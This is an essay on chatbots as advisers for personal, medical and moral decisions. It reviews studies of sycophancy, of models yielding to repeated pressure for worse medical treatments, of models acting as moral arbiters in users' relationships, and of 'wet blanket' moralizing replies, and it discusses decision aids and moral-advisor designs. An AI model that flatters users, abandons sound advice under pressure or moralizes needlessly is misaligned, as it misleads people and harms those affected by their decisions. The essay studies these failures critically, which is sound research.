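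Basu then tried six changes to the instructions, using only GPT-5.2 and the chest discomfort case. In one, the model had to score each treatment against several criteria, much as in multicriteria decision analysis. This raised the average index from 0.167 to 0.229, and five of the eight statements, up from four, moved the score in the expected direction. Having the model first report its own default leanings worked equally well. When the model listed the patient's values before recommending anything, the index fell slightly, to 0.146. None of these differences was statistically significant. Basu ran each combination only once and describes the work as a pilot. Newer models have since replaced all four in the study. A larger study would be worth doing, because many designers would probably assume that listing the user's values is enough.

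Advice can also change for reasons unrelated to anyone's values. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on 67 patients with unruptured brain aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery). When the prompt described the patient in the third person, all three models committed to a recommendation every time. When the patient spoke in the first person and expressed anxiety about treatment, Claude did not commit to one in 13 cases. All three models also recommended surgical clipping less often when the account was in the first person. Anxiety about surgery may be a good reason to wait, but changing "the patient" to "I" adds no information about what the patient cares about.

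### Telling users what they want to hear

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured how often Claude flatters people who ask it for advice. The study sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In about 38,000 of these (6%), people asked what they should do in their own lives. Just over half of those conversations were about health or careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about money.

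An automatic grader then checked for sycophancy by assessing whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic concentrated on relationships because that topic produced the most sycophantic conversations. In some of these, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account, and in others it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

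Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and in 9% of those where they didn't. Users pushed back most often about relationships, where sycophancy was more common anyway, so the topic may explain part of this gap. But other evidence suggests that flattery builds up over a conversation. Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Sweet Talkers*, put 2,400 romantic problems to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. As the conversations went on, both models became more likely to accept the user's premises and approve of the user's conduct, although Gemini's approval grew much less. When the researchers retold problems from the other person's side, the models' answers differed, and the difference grew in the follow-up replies.

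Anthropic wrote invented relationship conversations based on the ways people push back, and trained its next models on them. It then tested those models on real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. Each new model had to continue the conversation as if it had written the flattering replies, which makes it harder to change course. On relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training, since much else changed between the models. The test also used only difficult conversations, so it doesn't show that the 25% rate has halved in ordinary use.

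The grader was itself a version of Claude, and Anthropic's staff checked only a small part of its work by hand. The 9% also includes many conversations with probably little to flatter, such as those about which course to take for a qualification. Rates are much higher when researchers pick cases where the user seems to be at fault. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"; Lee, 2026) describes an experiment that Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They gave 11 models about 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Most commenters had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

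In experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues also found that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot left people surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or make up. Participants trusted that chatbot more and were keener to use it again. In an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart, 438 people discussed a relationship problem of their own with a chatbot that validated them, one that challenged them, or an ordinary one. Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees") that people enjoyed the validating chatbot more, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies. The ordinary chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one.

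Training a model on what users like tends to produce more flattery, but simply rewarding disagreement is not a good alternative. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that a model trained to push back may criticise users who have done nothing wrong, so it reports rates of excessive criticism alongside rates of sycophancy. A released model shows signs of this problem. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, meaning discouraging, dismissive or moralizing ones.

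Sonnet 5 also did badly in a different kind of test. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, wrote 450 cases in which someone seeks advice for an elderly parent, a child or an animal. A second language model played the carer, who either asked neutral follow-up questions or kept asking for a treatment that clinical guidance rates as worse. Sonnet 5's first answer to the neutral question was appropriate in 89% of cases. Among those cases, it had given inappropriate advice by the fifth reply in 19% of the neutral conversations and 70% of those where the carer pushed for the worse treatment. Most of the change came after the carer's first follow-up message. In one conversation, Sonnet 5 repeated its medical objections to giving a baby an unnecessary drug for spitting up milk, but offered the drug anyway.

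All six models in the main comparison gave way more often under this pressure, by between 10 and 51 percentage points. The size of the effect is uncertain, because on a matched set of conversations an automatic judge found a difference of 47 points, while two medical trainees found 20 and 17. The simulated carers were also more persistent than many real people would be. But the effect was in the same direction for every model and every judge.

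These results may be compatible with Basu's, even though his models hardly changed their advice and these changed theirs too much. The studies differed in their models, their cases and what they asked the model to do. Basu's patients stated a general priority once, such as a wish to avoid risk, and the model had to work out which treatment suited it. Mishra and colleagues' carers named the treatment they wanted and kept asking for it. A chatbot might well be poor at applying a general priority and still agree too readily with a repeated request. If so, the father's remark about his children would have less influence on the advice than his repeated statements that he wants the job.

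### Putting the model's judgment in place of the user's

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead people to believe things that aren't true, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their own values.

The researchers could not see whether users' values had changed, so they measured the potential for change. They rated a conversation as having no potential for distorting value judgments if Claude helped the user clarify their own values. The potential was moderate if Claude acted as the judge of right and wrong, as when someone asks to be told whether they are a good person. It was severe if the user systematically handed moral judgment over to Claude, for example by saying that they trusted only Claude's ethical guidance. According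 to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 conversation in 2,100 had severe potential. Far more of the risk was in personal subjects, with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle having moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems.

The researchers had a language model group similar conversations and summarise each group, so that they could describe these conversations without reading them. In one group, Claude acted as a moral arbiter in people's romantic lives. It called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users "you must leave", without helping them work out what they considered acceptable in a relationship. The conversations ran from 15 exchanges to more than 200. Users kept asking questions such as "am I wrong", accepted the answers, and in some cases decided to end the relationship because of them. In another group, Claude judged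 neighbours, colleagues and public figures, and sometimes divided the blame for a quarrel into percentages.

Users asked for nearly all of these verdicts and tended to like them. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that the user had adopted a judgment or done something that wasn't true to their values. This drop is less informative than it seems, because the researchers counted expressions of regret among those signs, and people who regret following advice will rate it badly.

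Companies often train chatbots with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models would discourage answers that take over a user's judgment or decision. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to do this, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. Selecting answers this way had little effect on how often Claude took over. So this kind of training may not cause the problem, but companies can't rely on it for a fix.

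The study has important weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their grader's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so "mild" and "moderate" count as close agreement. They found no confirmed case among the 1.5 million conversations in which a user had adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own, but people may not notice such a change or may not return to mention it. People may also resist advice more than these conversations suggest. *Tailored to you*, a study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

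A chatbot's verdict doesn't necessarily reflect its own values. Someone who asks "am I wrong?" after a quarrel with their partner usually hopes to hear "no", so a chatbot that calls the partner toxic may be flattering the user. The label may also be accurate if the user has said that the partner hit them.

A model's own leanings show most clearly in its recommendations when the user has stated no preference. In Basu's chest discomfort case, GPT-5.2's recommendation without a stated preference scored 4 for aggressiveness and Claude's scored 2. That two-point gap is larger than the average effect of a patient's statement, which was at most 1.1 points for any of the four models. The models may have used the scale differently, since each scored its own advice. But if the scores are roughly comparable, a patient's choice of chatbot could affect the advice more than the patient's stated preference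 does.

### Following values and following wishes

The father wants to take the promotion. He also values time with his children, which is a reason that can count for or against many choices. A chatbot that follows what he wants will help him write the acceptance letter, while one that follows what he values will point out that three nights away each week seems to conflict with what he said earlier, and ask how he sees the two fitting together.

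He might reply that the extra pay would let him give up his weekend job and see more of his children overall, in which case the promotion serves the value he started with. Or he might realise that he has wanted this recognition for years and had overstated how much he would give up for time at home. Either way, he can reasonably take the job, and the chatbot should then help him with the letter. What he said about his children at the start is evidence about his values, and he is free to revise it.

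Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, investigated whether people want an adviser to share their conclusions or their reasons. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then eight everyday dilemmas, each with advice from three chatbots. For someone who put close relationships first, the advice on a dilemma like the father's might run as follows:

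- **same decision, same reasons:** stay at home, because being present is how you care for your children;
- **same decision, different reasons:** stay at home, because it keeps you free for a bigger offer later;
- **different decision, same reasons:** take the promotion, because the money will help you care for them in the long run.

When asked which chatbot they would consult about a similar decision, people chose the one that agreed with their reasons but reached a different decision 40% of the time. They chose the one that agreed with both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that agreed only with their decision 29% of the time.

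This preference is modest, since choosing at random would give each chatbot 33%. The researchers also inferred the "same decision" from the questionnaire, so some participants may have favoured the other option. The result seems to contradict Hall and Hart's, in which people preferred to be validated. The most likely explanation is that Hall and Hart's participants brought their own relationship problems, while Park and colleagues' participants read dilemmas that the researchers had written and could more easily enjoy a good argument for the other side because they had nothing at stake.

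The experiment also shows that knowing someone's values doesn't settle what they should do. Care for one's children can be a reason to stay at home or to take the promotion. This is a problem for systems that personalise advice from a general profile. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) describes a system that estimates which of 19 broad values a question involves and adjusts the answer to the user's priorities among them. Its stated goal, rightly, is to reflect those priorities rather than to agree with as many of the user's decisions as possible. But the system can't infer from a high score for caring about family whether the father's children need more money or more of his time.

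### What fixed content prevents

A printed decision aid can't be tailored to flatter a reader, because its developers wrote it before they knew what any reader wanted. The plasterer hoping for a knee operation reads about the same three months of rehabilitation as everyone else. Fixed text may also be less persuasive than a conversation. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which an interactive writing assistant changed people's attitudes more than the same suggestions did as fixed text.

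A decision aid that calculates which option fits best applies a fixed rule to the weights the patient gives to each consideration, so the same weights always give the same result. Nobody can state such a rule for how a chatbot's advice depends on what the user has said.

Fixed content gives less protection against other people's values, since the developers' priorities can affect the attributes and scores they choose. But any slant a reviewer finds in one copy will be in every copy.

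The drawback of a leaflet is that it can't point out that the father's plan conflicts with what he had written about his children. A chatbot could keep some of the leaflet's protection against flattery, and still hold a conversation, by setting out the options and the facts before it asks which option the user favours. Developers can also test for flattery with Choi and colleagues' method, by describing the same quarrel to the chatbot twice, once from each partner's side. If the chatbot sides with the narrator both times, its verdict is no help to either partner.

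## What changes when the decision is a moral one

The father's decision about his promotion also affects his children, whom nobody has consulted. Researchers designed decision aids for a different sort of choice, such as what to do about a worn knee. In those cases it is usually reasonable to assume that every option is acceptable, that the person choosing bears most of the consequences, and that this person's own values, once they have the facts, determine which option is best.

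All three can fail in a moral decision. Suppose the daughter considering a care home thinks of telling her father he is going for a fortnight and then leaving him there. That may be wrong however convenient it is. Her father would be the one living there. And if she thinks old people's wishes hardly matter, helping her act on her values could make things worse for him. A critic could reasonably conclude that a decision aid is the wrong kind of help for moral questions.

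### Options that may be wrong

Listing an option suggests that a sensible person might choose it. If the daughter's worksheet has "tell him it's a short stay" next to "pay for a night carer", the lie looks like one more way of arranging care. She would write down its advantages (no argument, a quick move) and its drawbacks (he will be furious when he finds out). If avoiding an argument matters a lot to her, a weighted average could easily rank the lie first.

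One reply is that developers of medical decision aids also screen the options, leaving out, for example, knee operations that no competent surgeon would perform. Developers of a moral decision aid could likewise remove unacceptable options before the user weighs the rest. Many dilemmas, including the three that Rahman and colleagues used, also contain no plainly wrong option.

This reply suits a leaflet better than a conversation, because the person talking to a chatbot supplies the options. Moral limits also differ from the limits patients set for themselves. The plasterer who rules out more than six weeks off work can change his mind, but the daughter can't make the lie acceptable by deciding she doesn't mind lying. If she hasn't thought of the objection, someone else has to raise it.

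People also disagree about where the limits are. Many would condemn the lie to the father. Some who have looked after a parent with dementia might defend it if he would keep forgetting the truth and be upset by it again every morning. A chatbot would do better to discuss the option with the daughter and state plainly the objection that her father would lose his say in where he lives. Silently dropping the option would hide the disagreement from her, and listing it like any other would hide the objection. If she were thinking of emptying his bank account for herself, there would be no serious disagreement to report, and the chatbot should refuse to help.

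### Costs that fall on someone else

Medical decisions also affect people other than the patient. For example, somebody has to do the knee patient's shopping for several weeks. Witteman and colleagues describe the aim of shared decision making as a choice aligned with what matters to "the person or people affected by the decision", but normally only one person completes a values exercise.

The obvious fix is to add other people's interests to the list of attributes. Suppose the daughter is comparing a care home next to her office with one in her father's village. On invented scores, the home near the office gets 90 for her convenience and 20 for her father's wishes, and the village home gets 30 and 90. If she gives her father's wishes a weight of 30% and her convenience the rest, the home near the office scores 69 and the village home 48. If she raises the weight on his wishes to 60%, the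 village home scores 66 and the home near the office 48. The two homes score equally when that weight is about 46%.

The arithmetic is correct at every weight, but it can't determine how much weight her father's wishes ought to have. Someone who cared nothing for him could give his wishes a weight of zero and still calculate correctly. A knee patient who gives safety 15% is deciding how much risk to accept for herself, but the daughter has no similar right to accept loneliness on her father's behalf.

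It is better to talk to the father, if he can take part. He may care less about the village than his daughter thinks and more about seeing her on weekday evenings. Here the doctor's conversation with the patient is a more useful model than the worksheet, because it includes the person whose life is at issue. A chatbot that hears only from the daughter can at least ask what her father has said, when she last asked him, and whether he would agree with her account.

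The usual measures of success, which are decisional conflict, regret and values congruence, also assess only the person who chooses. A daughter who gave her father's wishes a weight of 30%, chose the home near her office, felt sure about it and never regretted it would score very well on all three, even if he was miserable there. A trial of moral advice would therefore also have to survey the other people affected by the decision.

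### Values that may need correcting

Suppose a grandfather can afford to pay one grandchild's university fees. His granddaughter and grandson are equally able and keen to go, but he favours the grandson because he thinks education matters less for girls. A values exercise would reveal this preference, and if he then paid for the grandson, a researcher would record that his choice matched his values.

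What looks like a bad value is often a false belief or a lapse of memory. The grandfather may assume that women stop working when they marry. If so, employment figures could change his mind. Or he may have promised years ago to treat all his grandchildren alike, but not connected that promise with the fees. An ordinary decision aid can help with both problems because it supplies facts and reminds people of things they care about.

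Giving anyone the job of correcting values is also risky, because the corrector may be the one who is mistaken. An adviser in a slave-owning society who nudged people towards respectable opinion would have talked some of them out of opposing slavery.

Neither point deals with a grandfather who knows the facts, has forgotten nothing, and still believes that boys matter more than girls. Clarifying his values would only help him act on them better. Teachers faced this problem half a century ago.

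### Values clarification in schools

In 1966 the American educators Louis Raths, Merrill Harmin and Sidney Simon published *Values and Teaching*, which set out a method they called values clarification for helping pupils who seemed confused or apathetic about how to live. Kazepides (1977), in *The Logic of Values Clarification*, lists the seven conditions something had to meet to count as a value. The pupil had to choose it freely, from alternatives, after thinking about them. The pupil also had to prize it, affirm it in public, act on it, and do so repeatedly. A goal, feeling or worry that met only some of the conditions was a "value indicator", and the teacher was to help the pupil develop it into a value.

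None of the seven conditions requires the value to be good. The grandfather meets them all if he has considered paying for his granddaughter, is proud of his decision, explains it over Sunday lunch, and does the same when the next two grandchildren apply.

*Values and Teaching* (Harmin and Simon, 1967), an article with the same title as the book, describes some of the classroom techniques. A teacher might ask a pupil who said he wanted top grades, "What's so good about top grades?" Every Monday, pupils handed in an ungraded "thought sheet" about anything on their minds. For the "value continuum", which resembled the sliders later used in decision aids, the teacher drew a line on the board with an extreme position at each end. For honesty, the extremes were never telling the truth and never telling a falsehood. The class then thought of positions in between. Harmin and Simon liked the line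 because it let a teacher introduce alternatives without seeming to favour any of them.

The topics suggested for values clarification lessons included television idols, religious tolerance and racial segregation in the lunchroom. A teacher could stay neutral about television idols without doing harm, but one who put segregation and integration at opposite ends of a line of possible positions, and showed no preference, would have given pupils a false impression of how good the arguments for segregation were.

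Critics called the method relativist, meaning that it made the truth about values depend on who held them. Kazepides argues that it reduced "valuable" to "valued", so that a pupil who had to say why something was valuable could only answer that he valued it. The word "clarification" was part of the problem, because people clarify an idea to find out what it is, but have to examine it to find out whether it is right. Kazepides also noticed that Raths, Harmin and Simon did not apply their relativism to their own method. They held that values are personal, but thought it "bad", at least by their own values, not to use the method.

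The criticism is fair to the theory but a little unfair to the practice. According to Kazepides, the movement told teachers to avoid "why" questions and not to challenge pupils. Yet Harmin and Simon recommend asking pupils how they know that a goal "is worthy or good", and they add that teachers need not always hide their own values or avoid arguing for them. A teacher who kept asking the grandfather that question would be doing more than clarifying his values. The title of Harmin's 1988 article in *Educational Leadership*, "Value Clarity, High Morality: Let's Go for Both", presents clarity and morality as separate aims.

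The method was extremely popular. One handbook sold 600,000 copies, according to *Synthesis of Research in Search of Effective Character Education*, a review from ASCD, an American association of educators. Researchers tested whether the method changed pupils' thinking about values, self-image, dogmatism, attitudes to school and behaviour, but the predicted change in any one of these seldom appeared in more than 20% of the studies. Counting studies is a crude measure because small ones can miss a real effect, but this is still a bad record for such a widely used method.

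Discussions of moral dilemmas had better results. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that moral reasoning develops in stages, had pupils argue about hard cases and exposed them to reasoning one stage above their own. In about 80% of the studies that lasted a semester, pupils' reasoning rose by a quarter to half a stage on average. This suggests that hearing a better argument changes people's reasoning more than stating their own view does. But none of the studies measured behaviour, so it is unclear whether the pupils also treated people better.

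Harmin and Simon were right, at least, that simple moralising has a bad record too. In a 1920s study of 10,865 young Americans, researchers gave them opportunities to cheat and found no necessary connection between teachers urging them to be honest and whether they were.

These results count against the hope that people will acquire better values by becoming clear about the ones they have. They don't show that a decision aid would fail with a moral question. The school programmes were meant to change pupils' characters, whereas an aid is meant only to improve one decision, and it supplies facts that the pupils did not get.

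### The doctor who interprets and the doctor who argues

Medicine has had its own argument about whether a helper should judge someone's values. In *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992), the doctors Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel describe four ideal types of doctor and imagine what each would tell a 43-year-old woman after surgery has revealed breast cancer that has not spread. She has recently divorced and gone back to work to support herself.

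| Doctor | View of the patient's values | Advice to this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Doctor and patient share the same objective values | Have radiotherapy and chemotherapy; a few hard months are worth it |
| Informative | The patient has fixed values and knows them | Here are the options and the survival figures; tell me what you want |
| Interpretive | The patient's values are unclear and may conflict | You need time to rebuild your life, so radiotherapy without chemotherapy seems to suit you; have I understood you? |
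| Deliberative | The patient can revise her values through discussion | Have radiotherapy and join a trial of chemotherapy, partly because it will help other women |

A decision aid does the informative doctor's job and, through its values exercise, some of the interpretive doctor's. The interpretive doctor helps the patient work out what she cares about and which treatment fits, and leaves her to correct the account. Neither the aid nor this doctor tells her that some of her priorities are better than others. The deliberative doctor also tries to persuade her that certain values are more worth having, such as helping future patients, which may not have been among her concerns until the doctor mentioned it.

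Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative doctor. Their main argument is that autonomy involves more than getting what one wants. People can also reflect on their wants and wish to change them, as a smoker may wish he didn't want to smoke, and they often need help to do this. An interpretive doctor could help the smoker see that he values cigarettes above his health, but couldn't tell him that he ought to value his health more, which we expect doctors to do. We also expect such advice when other people are at risk. Doctors urge patients with HIV to practise safer sex by appealing to their responsibility for others rather than to their own health.

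This model limits persuasion by having the doctor discuss only values connected with the illness and its treatment, and by leaving the decision to the patient. Emanuel and Emanuel also accept that other approaches are sometimes better. In their example, a 65-year-old woman has firmly decided against more chemotherapy if her leukaemia comes back. It returns a few months before the birth of her first grandchild, and she is torn. She probably needs an interpretive doctor to help her choose between two clear but conflicting wishes.

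The objections to the deliberative doctor are serious. Doctors have no special knowledge of how much health matters compared with everything else in life. A patient's care would depend on the values of the doctor she happened to see. She also came for treatment and may not want a moral discussion. Emanuel and Emanuel answer that doctors' values already matter to patients, who may look for an obstetrician who favours prenatal tests or one who doesn't routinely order many.

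That answer works less well for chatbots. A pregnant woman can ask her friends what an obstetrician is like, but few users know which values a chatbot tends to favour. Emanuel and Emanuel also say that the informative model may be right in a walk-in clinic, where the doctor has no continuing relationship with the patient. A chatbot advising a stranger about her marriage is in much the same position. After six months of conversations it will know her better, but it will still have heard only her side.

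Interpretation has its own danger, however. Emanuel and Emanuel warn that a hurried doctor may present his own values as the patient's, and that a frightened patient may accept them. In the September experiment, chatbots shifted people's priorities even though they had been instructed to help without recommending anything. If a chatbot tells the daughter, "I think you're giving your father's wishes too little weight", she can disagree, but if it tells her that deep down she needs more independence, she may take this for a discovery about herself. Open argument is easier to resist than a slanted interpretation, which is a good reason to label a chatbot's moral opinions as opinions.

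### An adviser that works from the user's standards

Two proposals for moral advice by computer differ in much the same way. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) begins with someone who wants to recycle a cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the rubbish from each bin goes. People often fall short of their own standards because they lack information, time or self-control. The proposed software would take a person's moral criteria, gather the relevant facts and identify the option that fits those criteria best, or rank the options by fit.

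The artificial adviser is modelled on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, has no personal stake or passions, and is always consistent. Firth's observer would give everyone the same verdict, whereas the adviser would in effect tell each user, "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". Two people with different principles could therefore get opposite advice about the same restaurant.

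In its basic form, this adviser resembles the informative doctor, since the user supplies the values and the software supplies everything else. But many people couldn't state their principles, so Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the software could ask what they think about various situations and work out rules from the answers, which is closer to interpretation. It could also take in the values of a partner or friend affected by a decision, for example by reminding a user who is booking dinner that his partner is vegetarian. This partly answers the objection about third parties, because it uses the partner's own standards instead of the user's guess at them. It would not help strangers or anyone the user chose not to include.

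Giubilini and Savulescu recognize that the adviser would serve a psychopath as efficiently as a saint. They propose basic "moral filters", chosen with the help of moral experts, that would, for instance, stop it from advising people to kill or steal. They admit that killing or stealing is occasionally justified, but think such cases are rare enough that people could manage them without the software. They defend the filters by arguing that liberal societies already enforce some rules on everybody, whatever each person believes, and this defense doesn't rely on any theory of moral truth.

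This answer is sound for theft but much less useful for the moral questions that people usually bring to a chatbot, where the possible wrong is legal and fairly small. A filter against stealing would not catch the daughter's lie, and a filter might or might not catch the grandfather's preference for boys, depending on how the experts wrote it. The idea also assumes that moral expertise exists and that programmers can put it into a machine, an assumption that *Limitations of Computational Morality* says still needs examination.

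The adviser might sometimes lead people to revise their values by showing them what those values imply. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine someone who adopts the utilitarian aim of doing as much good as possible. The software tells him to give away half his income, and he might give a third instead, or decide that he isn't a utilitarian after all. But this works only if the advice surprises the person, and the grandfather would not be surprised to hear that his principles favour his grandson.

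### An adviser that asks questions

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that people would be too passive if they used software that gives moral answers based on their values. Users would enter their values and then only have to accept or reject the answer, without needing to understand how it followed from those values. If the software stopped working, they might reason no better than before. Lara and Deckers also expect that people would be reluctant to change their values once a machine that seemed reliable had endorsed decisions based on them. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* adds that people's values often change, and that people may not recognise all of the values they hold.

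In their alternative, the user proposes an answer and the assistant questions it, much as Socrates questioned his companions. The user has the last word. The assistant would do six things, which can be tried on the grandfather:

- **check the facts**, by asking whether women really benefit less from a degree;
- **clarify concepts**, by asking what he means by education "mattering";
- **test the logic**, by pointing out that he claims to love his grandchildren equally;
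- **compare his view with others**, by telling him that most people would call it unfair and setting out the main ethical positions;
- **warn about his state of mind**, if he is tired, hungry or otherwise likely to reason badly;
- **help him carry out his decision** once he has made it.

A current chatbot could do most of this without special software. It would also do much more than a values exercise, because the third and fourth steps test a value as well as record it. Lara and Deckers describe an older teaching program that did something similar with a real case. Dax Cowart, who had terrible burns, wanted his doctors to stop treating him. Students watched interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother, and at intervals had to say whether the doctors should let him die. The program then showed them another point of view. Hearing from the people involved deals with the third-party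 problem better than a box labelled "effects on others".

Another example, an app from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, is much closer to multicriteria decision analysis. The user judges how an action would affect everyone concerned in terms of utility, rights, justice, the common good and virtue, then ranks these criteria. The app calculates a score and advises whether to reconsider. This helps people think about everyone involved, but a single score may let a gain in convenience offset a violation of somebody's rights, and users who care little about rights can rank them last.

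Lara and Deckers want the assistant to have no values of its own, and Lara (2021) repeats in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that it should be neutral between values and follow only rules of procedure. But Lara and Deckers also argue in their joint paper that "it is good to be consistent" is a value judgment, which someone could reject without a logical error. By their own reasoning, then, an assistant that presses people to be consistent cannot be neutral, even if the side it takes is a mild one. Volkman and Gabriels (2023) similarly argue in *AI Moral Enhancement* that the fourth step presents moral content as neutral knowledge.

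Consistency is not enough either. If the grandfather says that he doesn't love his grandchildren equally, and that boys simply matter more, he has removed the contradiction by making his view worse. The assistant could then only tell him that most people disagree. Under the deliberative doctor's approach, it could also tell him that he is wrong, and explain that his granddaughter has as much to gain as her brother and that her sex is no reason to give her less. He may ignore this, since it is his money, but it would be odd to call an adviser neutral for leaving out the most important point.

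The Socratic assistant is probably better for most users, because it asks for reasons and can lead people to change their minds. The adviser that works from the user's standards is better for someone who has settled values but lacks information, like the person holding the cup. Philosophers proposed both designs, but their arguments don't show how people would behave with either one. Questions can steer people too, so a developer would have to test a Socratic chatbot for slant as carefully as one that gives verdicts.

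### When the patient is a child, or the public is at risk

Researchers have already tested medical decision tools on decisions with a moral side. Trials by Bekker and colleagues (2004) and Kuppermann and colleagues (2014) concerned prenatal diagnosis, one by Witteman and colleagues (2015) concerned flu vaccination for children, and one by Peinado and colleagues (2020) concerned genetic sequencing of newborns. In each decision, a parent chooses and someone else bears much of the result, but the case for non-directive help differs among the three.

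Prenatal diagnosis can lead to a decision about whether to end a pregnancy. Some people believe termination is always wrong, and others believe a woman is entitled to choose it. No wording of a decision aid will satisfy both groups, because listing termination will seem to the first like approval and omitting it will seem to the second like taking the option away. The case for non-directive help rests on the view that a clinician has no authority to make the decision for the woman when people disagree so deeply and the law allows the choice. It does not assume that every option is morally equal or that only the woman is affected. Someone who thinks termination is a grave wrong to a third party will not accept this argument, and no values exercise can answer that objection.

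Non-directive help can still be morally serious. An aid could list medical problems and also describe family life with a disabled child in the words of parents and disabled people. A woman may decide that she doesn't want a prenatal test because she would continue the pregnancy whatever it showed. Helping her realize this before the test is useful whichever side of the moral argument is right.

A parent's decision about flu vaccination affects the child, who is too young to decide, and everyone the child might infect. If a well-informed parent dislikes vaccines and refuses, the decision counts as a success on the usual measure, which is whether the choice matches the parent's values. But a classmate with a weak immune system has had no say. The multicriteria exercise did not improve the match between parents' values and choices, and even if it had, it would have left out the classmate.

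Adding "protects other people" to the aid's list of attributes helps less than it might seem, because one child's vaccination makes only a tiny difference to any particular stranger's risk. A parent who sees the true figure may sensibly give it almost no weight. If a million parents reason the same way, the combined effect could be large, so the aid would need to show what happens when many people make the same choice as well as what follows from one. A doctor could go beyond giving information and recommend the vaccine for the sake of others, as doctors do when they urge patients with HIV to practise safer sex. The parent can weigh the recommendation properly if the doctor says openly that protecting other people is part of the reason.

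Newborn sequencing reads a baby's DNA for signs of disease. The baby is the person most affected but won't be able to express a preference until later. If a test could find a treatable illness of early childhood, waiting may do serious harm, and the parents' mild dislike of tests is a poor reason to refuse. Parents have a better reason to refuse results about a disease that begins at 50 and has no treatment in childhood, because the child might grow up to prefer not to know, and the family can't unlearn the result.

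Having the parents rate on a slider how much they value knowing would measure the wrong person's wishes in both cases. It would be more useful to separate the results a doctor could act on during childhood from those that can wait, and to ask the parents their reason for deciding about the second kind before their child can.

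## A decision aid for a moral question, worked through

Ruth is 56 and works four days a week as a dental receptionist. Her father, Derek, is 81, lives alone ten minutes away and has early dementia. He has fallen twice since October and once left the gas on. Ruth cooks for him, sleeps at his house three nights a week and is worn out. Just after his diagnosis, she promised him she would never put him in a care home. She now asks a chatbot whether she should move him into one.

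Ruth and the tool that helps her are invented, and nobody has tested the tool. Ruth made her promise to the man who would have to move, whereas the daughter in the earlier examples made hers to her late mother.

The designers could build on paper aids that families already have for this choice. In *Making Choices*, Allan, Comeau and colleagues (2000) gave relatives a workbook that takes 30 to 45 minutes and compares care at home with a care facility. A London team later wrote a manual for family carers and tested it in a ten-week trial, publicly recorded in ISRCTN's *The DECIDE study*. Carers who got the manual had about 12 points less decisional conflict than those who didn't, though only 41 took part. The international standards also apply, since Stacey and colleagues include "location of care" among the decisions that aids can support.

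### Who decides what

Ruth's question assumes that the decision is hers, and it may not be. Alzheimer's Society's *Care homes and other options*, a booklet for families in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, explains that a person with dementia who is capable of making this decision must make it themselves. It also tells carers that nobody can force them to provide care. So there are two decisions here. Derek decides where he lives, for as long as he is able to, and Ruth decides how much care she will go on giving. The chatbot could begin like this:

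> Your father may still be able to decide where he lives. You can decide how much help you give him, what you suggest to him and how you talk to him about it. Shall we start with those?

A chatbot can't tell from Ruth's messages whether Derek is capable of deciding. A man who can no longer manage his bank account may still understand what leaving his house would mean. The chatbot can ask Ruth what Derek has said about moving, whether he can explain the options back to her, and whether he has given anyone legal power to decide for him. If she is in doubt, she needs help from his GP or a social worker.

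How well Derek can decide also depends on how people ask him. Zhong and colleagues describe a study of 100 care-facility residents with dementia, who talked through two medical decisions with and without pictures and short written sentences. Judges who listened to recordings scored their decision making at 84.3 on average with the pictures and text, and 49.1 with speech alone. The study was not randomised, but the gap is large. The chatbot could make a page of pictures, one for each option, for Ruth and Derek to go through together.

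Leaving Derek out of the decision would do harm even if the move went well. Lord, Livingston and colleagues (2016) interviewed 13 carers and seven people with dementia for *How people with dementia and their families decide about moving*. One man in a care home found it "rather humiliating frankly to be treated as incompetent". Seven is a small number, but all seven were well enough to consent to an interview, so they were probably much like Derek.

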